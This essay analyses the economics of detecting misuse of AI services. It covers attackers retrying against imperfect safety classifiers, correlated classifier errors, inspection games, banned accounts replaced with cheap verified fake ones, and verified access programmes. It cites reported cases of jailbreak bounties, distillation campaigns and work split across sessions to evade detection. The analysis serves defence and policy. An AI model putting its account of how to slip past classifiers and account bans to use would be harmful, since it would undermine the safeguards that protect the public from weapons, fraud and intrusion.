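$$1-(1-m)^n$$

The example classifier has a recall of 90%, so $m$ is 10%. Any one attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90% chance. If the provider cut $m$ to 1%, the attacker would need 230 attempts for the same 90% chance, and about 2,300 if $m$ were 0.1%. The number of attempts needed rises roughly in proportion as $m$ falls, but an attacker who can keep trying will still eventually succeed.

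Some attempts are more promising than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of the formula that gives each attempt its own probability $m_i$:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-m_i)$$

Jones and colleagues explain why a model can pass its safety tests and still fail once deployed. If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test with 1,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million queries would almost certainly produce at least one such answer. They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to work, so an attacker may gain more from one good query than from thousands of poor ones.

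### When several steps have to go unnoticed

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that many valuable defences don't remove any flaws. Some force an intruder to combine several flaws to reach anything worth having, and others detect the intruder early enough to limit the damage. For biological weapons, OpenAI similarly assumes that an attacker would probably need help with several steps.

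Suppose an attack takes $k$ steps, and the provider closes the account the first time it detects one. An account then completes the attack with probability $m^k$, so the attacker needs an average of

$$\frac{1}{m^k}$$

accounts. With $m$ at 10%, that is ten accounts for one step and 100,000 for five. The table adds two less accurate classifiers.

| Steps needed | Accounts if the classifier misses 10% | If it misses 50% | If it misses 90% |
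|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | 2.9 |

Requiring many steps therefore helps the defender more when the classifier is already good. A long attack is nearly hopeless against a classifier that catches 90% of the steps, but easy against one that catches only 10%, as might happen with subtle misuse.

The figure of 100,000 accounts also depends on the attacker having to start again after losing an account. Someone collecting written answers can keep the ones they already have. Each step then takes ten attempts on average, nine of which end in the loss of an account, so over five steps the attacker loses an average of 45 accounts and needs 46 in total, including the one still open at the end.

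A provider also couldn't close every account after one detection, because too many innocent users would lose theirs. If the example service has 100 million accounts, each averages ten exchanges a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and assuming false flags are independent, about 14% of innocent accounts would be flagged at least once within a month and 84% within a year.

A service could instead wait for several alarms before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calls such rules "m-strike policies". In its simulations, they did worse than a simple rule for how long to wait before acting on an alarm. If the example service closed accounts after three flags in a month, it would close about 50,000 innocent accounts a month (0.05%) instead of 14 million. But an attacker who could retry a blocked step from the same account would need only about 5,700 accounts for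 a five-step attack, instead of 100,000. In practice, flags would also cluster on people such as toxicologists, who would lose their accounts far more often than the average innocent user.

### When the classifier repeats its mistakes

Both formulas treat attempts as independent. In practice, a classifier that misses or catches a request once will often do the same with similar requests.

A classifier that misses 10% of misuse on average might do so unevenly. For example, one attacker in ten might have found a kind of request that it misses 90% of the time, while it misses only about 1% of what the other attackers send. After 22 attempts, only about 30% of attackers would have succeeded at least once, compared with 90% if the misses were independent. For a five-step attack, the attackers who had found that kind of request would need fewer than two accounts on average, while the others would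 need about 5.9 billion.

An auditor that repeats the same mistakes lowers the average chance of getting one request through, but can make a long attack far easier for anyone who finds the right weakness. The average miss rate of 10% is too low for attackers who find that weakness and too high for those who don't.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this unevenness in data on repeated attempts to get several leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the success rate averaged over all the prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because some prompts almost never worked. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which eventually answered every prompt.

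If each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding against every target, attackers would succeed against 99% of targets after 44 attempts on each. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0% and 20% across targets, with the same average, they would need 499 attempts on each. Almost all the extra effort goes into the few hardest targets. An attacker who doesn't care which target they succeed against can skip those, but one who needs a particular answer may have to keep trying a hard target.

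The same problem arises when a provider uses several safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts and their errors are independent, both miss 1%, and the attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of getting at least one past both. If they miss the same attempts, 10% get past both, and the attacker needs only 22.

In the 1980s, software engineers tested this kind of independence in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They found that programs written by different people sometimes contained the same mistake, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

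Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For one pair of closely related Llama models, this happened 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models. A second accurate classifier may therefore add less protection than you would expect from its test score. A different kind of safeguard may add more, as Anthropic found when it combined a probe with a separate classifier.

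### Anderson's argument about software flaws

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson used a statistical argument to explain why attack is easier than defence. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian has to stop him and can draw on ten million hours of testing a year.

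After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. Anderson reckoned that Brian would find it after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. Brian keeps losing despite having 10,000 times the resources, because he has to find nearly all the bugs, while Paddy can use any one of them.

Anderson's numbers are inconsistent. If there are a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find, testers find one bug per 1,000 hours. In ten million hours a year, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs, not 100,000, and his chance of having found Paddy's would be 1%. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, since Brian would need about 69 years to have an even chance of finding that bug.

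Anderson considered several things that might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 times as many hours and has to find helpers or trade information, but he still needs far fewer hours than Brian, the defender. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a large class of bugs at once. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, though Anderson doubted that software companies would do so soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract.

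A classifier can also have too many weaknesses for a provider to expect to find them all. Retraining is the closest equivalent to the better compiler because it can block most uses of a technique at once. Anthropic's retraining did this after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards.

But Paddy can test the program on his own computer, where Brian can't see him, while someone attacking a hosted model has to test it on the provider's machines. Every failed attempt leaves a record that the provider can study. The provider also doesn't need to know about a weakness in advance if it notices someone using it. It loses this advantage when people can download the model, because they can then search for weaknesses in private.

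### How long testers took to find failures

Anthropic's tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* give some idea of the effort involved. The company offered testers a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round, for getting a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a failure as high-risk if a single approach got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

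| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Queries per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |
| Probe with separate classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 |

Four of the 13 failures in the oldest system worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that each one took an average of 27 hours to find. Its successor, the exchange classifier, had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find.

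These numbers suggest progress but are too small to measure it well. Even if the first two systems had been equally strong, the successor would have done at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time taken to find a high-risk failure doesn't rise steadily either. It averaged 33 hours in the two-stage cascade, while the only such failure in the newest system took 30 of the roughly 1,736 hours that testers spent on it. Experts outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked on all the questions, though only with substantial effort.

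One failure in 113,000 queries doesn't give the value of $m$, because the testers learned as they went and their attempts weren't independent. When a failure works on most of the questions, the classifier is repeating the same mistake, and an attacker who has found it has a good chance of succeeding with the next request. The attacker pays for the search only once. At 50 dollars an hour, 100 hours of work costs 5,000 dollars, or five dollars a request if the attacker can use the result 1,000 times before the provider fixes it. How quickly the provider notices and retrains may therefore matter as much as how long the search took.

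The testers also had an advantage over real attackers. Anthropic counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so finding a high-risk failure in the exchange classifier took an average of at least 5,600 refusals. On a public service, a tester with that many refusals would probably have lost many accounts.

### A simple inspection game

Whether losing accounts discourages an attacker depends on how much each loss hurts and on how the provider and the attacker respond to each other. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their models, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who may be breaking the rules.

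Ticket inspection on public transport is a familiar example. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses this case to explain why inspectors should check some passengers but not all. If they checked nobody, passengers who thought only of money wouldn't buy tickets, while if they checked everybody, all passengers would buy tickets and there would be no fines to collect. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at rates of checking and fare dodging where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. At those rates, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus suggests that Munich did worse partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

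The game needs two changes to fit the auditing of an AI service. The provider collects no fines, so its reward for catching misuse is the harm it prevents. And its checks sometimes accuse innocent people. Let

- $G$ be the attacker's gain from undetected misuse,
- $F$ the penalty if the provider detects it,
- $d$ the probability that an audit detects misuse,
- $c$ the cost of an audit,
- $L$ the loss that detection averts,
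- $\alpha$ the false-positive rate of an audit, and
- $\varphi$ the cost of a false alarm.

The provider audits a share $a$ of accounts, and a share $q$ of the people it might audit choose misuse.

An attacker gets caught with probability $ad$. In that case they lose the gain and pay the penalty, so the expected profit from misuse is

$$(1-ad)G-adF=G-ad(G+F)$$

Legitimate use brings the attacker no extra profit. The attacker is indifferent between the two when this expression equals zero, which gives the equilibrium audit rate:

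$$a^*=\frac{G}{d(G+F)}$$

Now take the provider's side. An audit always costs $c$. If the account is misusing the model, which has probability $q$, the audit averts an average loss of $dL$. If the account is innocent, the audit causes an average loss of $\alpha\varphi$ through false alarms. The provider is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

$$q\,dL=c+(1-q)\,\alpha\varphi$$

and solving for $q$ gives the equilibrium misuse rate:

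$$q^*=\frac{c+\alpha\varphi}{dL+\alpha\varphi}$$

Suppose an attacker stands to gain 100 dollars from a fraud that would cost the victim 200, and a penalty would cost the attacker 1,900. An audit takes a reviewer six minutes and costs two dollars. Audits detect 90% of the misuse they examine and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent users they examine. Each false accusation costs 100 dollars. Under these assumptions, the provider audits 5.6% of accounts, and 1.7% of the people it might audit misuse the service. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

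| Change | Audit rate | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Audit costs $4 instead of $2 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| False-positive rate of 10% instead of 1% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Audit detects 10% of misuse instead of 90% | 50% | 14% |
| Penalty of $3,800 instead of $1,900 | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Costlier audits lead to more misuse because the provider audits only when it expects to prevent enough harm to justify the expense. If misuse falls below 1.7%, audits cost more than they save, so the provider does fewer of them and misuse rises again. False alarms also increase misuse because they make each audit more expensive. When audits are bad at detecting misuse, as they are in subtle cases, the provider has to do more of them and still ends up with more misuse.

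The formula for $q^*$ gives the break-even probability for blocking when a check costs nothing and blocks everything. In that case $c = 0$ and $d = \alpha = 1$, so the misuse rate is $\varphi/(L+\varphi)$.

At the example service, only 0.18% of flagged exchanges are misuse, far below the break-even rate of 1.7% in the table. If all the misuse were fraud of this kind, reviewing a flagged exchange would cost about three dollars, including the expected cost of false alarms, and prevent about 32 cents of harm. A provider that considered only these amounts wouldn't review flagged exchanges until fraudsters made about nine times as many attempts. If each case caused 10,000 dollars of harm, the break-even rate would be about 0.03%, and reviews would be well worth the money.

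The game describes only people who would commit fraud if the odds were good enough. Most of the service's users would never do so, whatever it paid, but the provider can't easily tell the two groups apart.

### Why a larger penalty may not reduce misuse

In the last row of the table, doubling the penalty halves the number of audits but has no effect on misuse. The heavier penalty would deter attackers if the provider kept auditing as often as before. But once attackers start to give up, auditing is no longer worthwhile, so the provider cuts audits until misuse is attractive again.

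Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, call this the central paradox of law enforcement and argue that it comes partly from treating the populations of citizens and inspectors as infinitely large. They simulated finite populations in which people copied more successful members of their own group. Chance fluctuations eventually led to either no citizens or all citizens committing crimes. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and least likely to die out when penalties were in between.

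When inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens, however, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. If crime started out too rare to make inspecting worthwhile, inspectors stopped inspecting, criminals went unpunished, and crime took over completely. An AI service also has very few reviewers for its number of users, and misuse is rare enough to make reviews look wasteful. But a company can choose to keep auditing at a loss, which the inspectors in the simulation couldn't do.

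If the provider commits to auditing slightly more than 5.6% of accounts, and attackers believe it, misuse is no longer worthwhile and its rate in the model falls from 1.7% to zero. The audits would cost about 17 cents per account, averaged over all accounts. Avenhaus and colleagues call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. It is hard to sustain because audits that deter all misuse find none, and a manager looking for savings may conclude that they are unnecessary.

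In Avenhaus's model of arms control, the inspecting authority checks every time and announces the rate of false alarms it will accept. If the rate is too low, the test misses so many violations that a state can gain from cheating, so the authority has to accept some false alarms to deter anyone. False alarms also make honesty less rewarding by hurting honest states, so the authority has to accept even more of them than it otherwise would. Rothenstein and Zamir's *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* studies inspections with both false alarms and misses, where damage grows for as long as a violation goes undetected.

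In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) let the auditor choose the penalty. Their main example is a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can inspect only some of the records, so it chooses how likely each one is to be inspected and how severely to punish violations. An employee who knows these choices then picks the most profitable record to look at. Blocki and colleagues assume that the employee knows the strategy because an audit, like good encryption, should work even when its design is public. In Munich, by contrast, the checks became less effective once passengers could recognise the inspectors.

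Punishment has a drawback in this model, because severe penalties may make a hospital a fearful and less productive place to work. An AI provider has a similar problem, since harsher penalties also fall on people it wrongly accuses. If banning accounts for longer raised the cost of a false alarm from $100 to $500, the equilibrium misuse rate in the example would rise from 1.7% to 3.8%, because audits would do more damage and the provider would run them only when misuse was more common.

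Later papers model conditions closer to those of a large service. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) lets the defender inspect several targets at once. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many different agents who respond to the audit policy, and looks for a policy that works tolerably well even if they settle on the equilibrium worst for the auditor. It contrasts this problem with patrol planning, where the cost of inspection doesn't grow with the number of attackers.

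### What a ban costs the attacker

No audit rate can exceed 100%. If the formula for $a^*$ gives a larger number, misuse remains profitable even when the provider audits every account. Setting $a$ to 1 shows the smallest penalty that can deter an attacker:

$$F\ge\frac{(1-d)G}{d}$$

If an attacker stands to gain 100 dollars and audits detect 90% of misuse, the penalty has to be at least 11 dollars to deter the attacker. If audits detect only 10%, it has to be at least 900 dollars.

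These figures assume that an attacker who is detected loses the gain, but an audit done afterwards may come too late to take it away. If the attacker keeps the gain, the penalty has to be at least $G/d$, which is 111 dollars at 90% detection and 1,000 dollars at 10%.

A ban may cost an anonymous attacker much less, because they only have to buy another account. Many online platforms try to prevent fake accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and some companies sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied this market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, and tracked prices at more than 500 platforms for a year, up to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

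| Country | Average price of verifying one fake account |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

These prices are for social media and commercial sites in general, and AI providers may be harder to deceive, especially if they ask for a payment card or proof of identity. The codes also don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90%. Even so, a penalty of 26 cents is far below 11 dollars, let alone 900. With $F$ this low, the formula gives an audit rate of about 111%, so audits can't deter the attacker.

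Some attackers treat accounts as disposable. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones.

At 26 cents each, the 46 accounts for a five-step attack would cost about 12 dollars if the attacker could keep the results from closed accounts. If the attacker had to start again each time an account was closed, the attack would take 100,000 accounts, which would cost 26,000 dollars, or 493,000 dollars at Japanese prices. Opening that many accounts would also be easier to notice than opening 46.

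An audit that can't deter misuse can still prevent some of it. If the provider checks everything and blocks 90% of the frauds in the example, it reduces the harm by 90%, but attackers have no reason to stop trying, so the provider has to keep paying for the checks. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in some categories, which raises $F$ a little each time. A ban hurts a business that has built its product on the model, or a researcher who has passed an identity check, much more than it hurts a fraudster with a stock of spare accounts.

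## When auditing costs favour the attacker, and when they do not

Cheap accounts let attackers keep trying, but attackers have the advantage only if stopping an extra attempt costs the provider more than making one costs them. A precise definition of the offence-defence balance is therefore a ratio of marginal costs: how much the defender must add to cancel one more dollar of attacker spending. Let $F(A,D)$ be the success an attacker can expect after spending $A$ against a defender who spends $D$. The ratio is

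$$\rho=\frac{\partial F/\partial A}{-\,\partial F/\partial D}$$

The numerator of the marginal ratio $\rho$ is how much one more dollar spent on attack raises the attacker's success, and the denominator is how much one more dollar spent on defence lowers it. If $\rho$ is 5, the defender must spend five dollars to cancel one dollar of attack. Glaser and Kaufmann compared total costs, which would include the full cost of screening innocent traffic, while the marginal ratio includes only the part that grows when attackers do more.

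At the example service, 100 of the day's 1,000 cases of misuse get through. Suppose attackers double their attempts to 2,000. To keep the number that get through at 100, the provider needs a recall of 95%. If scores are normally distributed and the provider lowers the threshold to reach that recall, the false-positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.17%, which adds about 1.2 million false alarms a day. At a dollar an attempt, the attackers spend an extra 1,000 dollars. At ten cents a fallback, innocent users lose an extra 121,000 dollars, which is 121 times what the attackers spend.

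The provider may have a cheaper response. Suppose it could reach the same recall by retraining the classifier for 50,000 dollars, with no extra false alarms, and attackers took 100 days to find a new weakness. Spread over those 100 days, retraining would cost 500 dollars a day, and the ratio would be 0.5. The same attack can therefore favour either side, depending on how cheaply the provider can respond.

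### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether the balance stays the same as both sides spend more. They give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go round it, so a defender who doubles its length to close the gap gets much more than twice the protection.

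Their model of software flaws works in a similar way. A program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs $D$. Until either side has found them all, the attacker can expect to hold

$$S=A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker holds 0.9 on average. If each finds five, the attacker holds 2.5. If each finds nine, the number is back to 0.9, and if both find all ten, it is zero. More investment on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

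Anderson's story of Paddy and Brian is at the low end of this curve. In a year, Paddy finds one of a million bugs and Brian finds 10,000, or 1%. If both worked 50 times as hard, Paddy would find 50 bugs and Brian would find half of the million, leaving Paddy with about 25 that Brian had missed. At 100 times the effort, Brian would find every bug, leaving Paddy with none.

Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern: (1) the defender can defeat an attack at any point it covers fully, (2) it can cover every point if it spends enough, (3) the attacker can find a gap if the defender spends less, and (4) a single gap is enough to do some harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss, and if a ship fired enough of them to close every path, they would get in each other's way. If the condition isn't met, then when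 both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through.

Auditing resembles both cases. A classifier's weaknesses are like software flaws, so a provider that finds and closes most of them should eventually gain the advantage, as long as new models and retraining don't introduce new ones faster than it closes them. The provider also benefits if its testers search where attackers search, because in the model an overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender. Repeated attempts are more like missiles, because if attackers send twice as many requests and the provider checks each one as before, twice as many get through. Extra checks on each request help only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and each one that can block a request adds false alarms.

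Subtle misuse doesn't meet the first condition, because reading an exchange in full doesn't reveal facts that aren't in it. The reversal that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe is therefore plausible for overt misuse and for techniques that many attackers share. To detect subtle misuse, the provider has to obtain information that isn't in the exchange.

Even where the pattern holds, the defender has to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about companies that neglect computer security. An AI provider is similarly tempted to underinvest, since much of the harm from missed misuse falls on other people.

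### The case for an attacker advantage

The usual argument that auditing costs favour the attacker has four premises: the provider must examine everything, subtle misuse looks like ordinary use, attackers can easily retry, and false alarms hinder defenders.

Request volume adds less to auditing costs than it seems to, because machine screening has become so cheap that one more malicious request costs the provider less than a thousandth of a cent. But this applies only to the work machines do. When the provider lowers its threshold to catch more misuse, the change still affects a billion exchanges, and people still have to review the resulting alarms or put up with them.

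The premise that harmful use resembles ordinary use is stronger. Anthropic's September report describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to buy goods for customers that were probably in Russia's government and defence industry. Requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked mundane. The best objection is that people who need a lot of help leave a lot of records. The same man had Claude write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls, which has no innocent explanation. But a provider can use such records only if it keeps them and knows whose they are. Another operation in the report, a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, reached Claude through a zero-retention service to keep its content hidden.

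There is also good evidence that attackers can easily retry. One AI company trying to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

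But serious harm usually takes many steps, and a model can't perform all of them. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work among sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Each return gave Anthropic another chance to notice. This helps defenders much less against data theft, where a few steps can be enough and AI agents take them quickly. In one intrusion, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, which leaves little time for a review.

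The last premise is that false alarms interrupt the security workers and biologists who protect everyone else, while an attacker can switch to a less cautious model. But attackers also have to deal with false alarms.

### The attacker's false positives

A fraudster has to pick a few promising victims out of a large population, and every hour spent on somebody who never pays is a false positive. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what this does to the fraudster's profits. Suppose a successful attack brings a net gain of $G$, an unsuccessful one costs $C$, and a share $d$ of the population would pay if attacked. Attacking everybody is profitable only if

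$$d>\frac{C}{G+C}$$

This is the provider's break-even rule with the roles reversed. If one person in 100 would pay, the gain must exceed 99 times the cost.

When attacking everybody is unprofitable, a fraudster has to choose targets, which is harder when victims are rarer. Herley considers a fraudster who can rank a likely victim above an unlikely one 90% of the time and gains nine times the cost of an attack from each victim. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those people. If one in 100 would pay, it reaches only 34%, so making potential victims ten times rarer cuts the number of actual victims almost 24-fold. When potential victims are already much rarer than that, a further tenfold fall can cut the number about 1,000-fold.

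Choosing targets better would help, but a fraudster learns whom to target from past victims, and when victims are rare there are few to learn from. Competing criminals are also unlikely to share their results. Herley thinks this explains why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. The emails cost almost nothing to send, but the correspondence that follows takes hours. A story that most people recognise as a scam puts off those who would have backed out later anyway.

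AI weakens this objection by lowering $C$. The operators of the fake dating apps in Anthropic's report ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Suppose a successful fraud brings in 2,000 dollars, and AI cuts the cost of pursuing one person from 20 dollars to 20 cents. Pursuing everybody is then worthwhile if about 0.01% of people are willing to pay, down from 1%. Anthropic says lower labour costs similarly make previously marginal targets of computer intrusions worth attacking.

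The same calculation can also favour the provider. If auditing raised the fraudsters' cost from 20 cents to two dollars by forcing them onto a worse model or a more expensive route, they would have to be as selective as if potential victims had become ten times rarer. Auditing can therefore reduce fraud without stopping any particular fraudster. It does much less against someone building a weapon, because they don't have to search a population for victims.

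### Verified access

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side has the advantage is probably less useful than finding ways to move the balance towards defence. One way is verified access, in which a provider checks who certain users are and what work they do, then sets separate thresholds for them. These checks supply some of the facts missing from the audited text.

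Suppose professionals who work on dual-use subjects account for 1% of the exchanges at the example service and half of its false alarms. The provider verifies them, and only one of the day's 1,000 cases of misuse remains in the verified group. The table assumes normally distributed scores and 90% recall in both groups at the old threshold.

| Group | Exchanges a day | False alarms | True alarms | Precision |
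|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, one threshold | 1 billion | 500,000 | 900 | 0.18% |
| Everybody else, old threshold | 990 million | 250,000 | 899 | 0.36% |
| Verified users, old threshold | 10 million | 250,000 | 0.9 | 0.0004% |
| Verified users, higher threshold | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.03% |

Precision doubles for the remaining users, although the classifier is no better than before. For verified users, the provider can raise the threshold until false alarms fall from 250,000 to 1,000 a day. Recall in that group drops to about 32%, but because misuse there is rare, the service misses only about four more cases a week.

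Whether this is worthwhile again depends on how much harm each missed case causes. At a dollar per false alarm, verified users save 249,000 dollars a day. If each missed case causes 10,000 dollars of harm, the extra misses cost about 5,800 dollars a day. At a million dollars each, they cost 584,000 dollars a day, more than the savings, and the provider should keep a stricter threshold for that kind of misuse even among verified users. When Anthropic planned its first access programme for biologists in June, it proposed lifting Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards for them while leaving the cybersecurity ones in place.

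Anthropic's programme for security work began with very few users. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. CyberScoop reports that the project started with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, by which time the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program.

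Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biological work.

Verified access excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the project's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 organisations by that measure is sensible, but it leaves out small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software. Later programmes are broader, though a self-employed tester or a scientist at an obscure institute will probably still find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than an employee of a large company. Applicants also give up some privacy, since they have to tell the provider who they are and what they are working on.

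Verification also makes some logins worth stealing. If thieves used verified accounts for 20 of the example service's daily cases of misuse, the service would miss about 14 of them, compared with two under the ordinary threshold. Anthropic says criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Others obtained ordinary access keys from Anthropic's customers. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of the keys' owners.

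Confirming a user's identity may not reveal what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their research was basic or defensive. Those scientists could have passed an identity check and answered questions about their intentions honestly, so a provider would have had to know about the institution behind them to recognise the purpose of their work.

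### Identity checks, random audits and shared findings

For ordinary users, identity checks can make each account harder to replace. The 46 accounts needed for the five-step attack in the last section would cost about 12 dollars at 26 cents each. If an identity check raised the price to 50 dollars per account, they would cost 2,300 dollars. Anthropic asks for identification when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that don't provide it.

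Limiting identity checks to suspicious accounts reduces the loss of privacy. In the earlier example, a monitor wrongly flagged about 100,000 of a service's 100 million accounts, so the other 99.9% of innocent users could stay anonymous. But those asked for documents would again include many biologists and security workers, and some innocent people have no suitable documents or live where the provider offers no service. Criminals can also get round the checks. One group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions.

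In a random deep audit, a provider picks accounts regardless of their classifier scores and has someone study each one at length, to find misuse that the classifier can't detect. On a large public service this finds almost nothing. If 50 of 100 million accounts are harmful, reviewers who study 1,000 accounts a day, at half an hour each, will find a harmful one about every five and a half years.

Random audits make more sense for a small group with a lot of power. If the example service had 20,000 verified accounts, 100 audits a day would cover them all in 200 days and take about 50 hours of work a day. The prospect of an audit is also more likely to deter verified users, who can't easily replace their accounts.

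Random audits by human reviewers expose confidential work to strangers who have no reason to suspect its author. A drug company's work may include unpublished compounds, and a security firm's may include flaws that haven't been fixed. Anthropic's rules on when employees may open retained conversations don't allow such audits, so Anthropic would have to change the rules or leave random audits to a model.

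Companies can also share what they find. The operators of the dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no provider saw the whole scheme. Anthropic told the other companies about the parts that involved them. Outsiders can help too. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner gave Anthropic a tip that led it to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

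If a ban at one company makes it harder to start again at another, sharing raises the attacker's costs but also spreads mistakes. If five companies each wrongly banned a different 0.05% of their users and honoured one another's bans, an innocent person who used all five would face a 0.25% risk of being banned from all of them. The companies would also be sharing information about people whose guilt nobody had established.

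Attackers can also read published findings. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code tends to help defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders can help repair them, whereas an army gains little by revealing where its mines are. Publishing a list of fraudulent web addresses is more like publishing code, because many people can use the list to block them. Companies have good reason to share an unrepaired weakness in a classifier privately, since it is more like the location of a mine.

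### What Anthropic detected from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's report covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of Claude's abilities. It shows that individuals and small groups now attempt operations that used to require a team. The activist with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July.

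Many operations achieved less than their size suggests. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of them drew almost no response. Safeguards also limited the help some users got. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on stronger models kept the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

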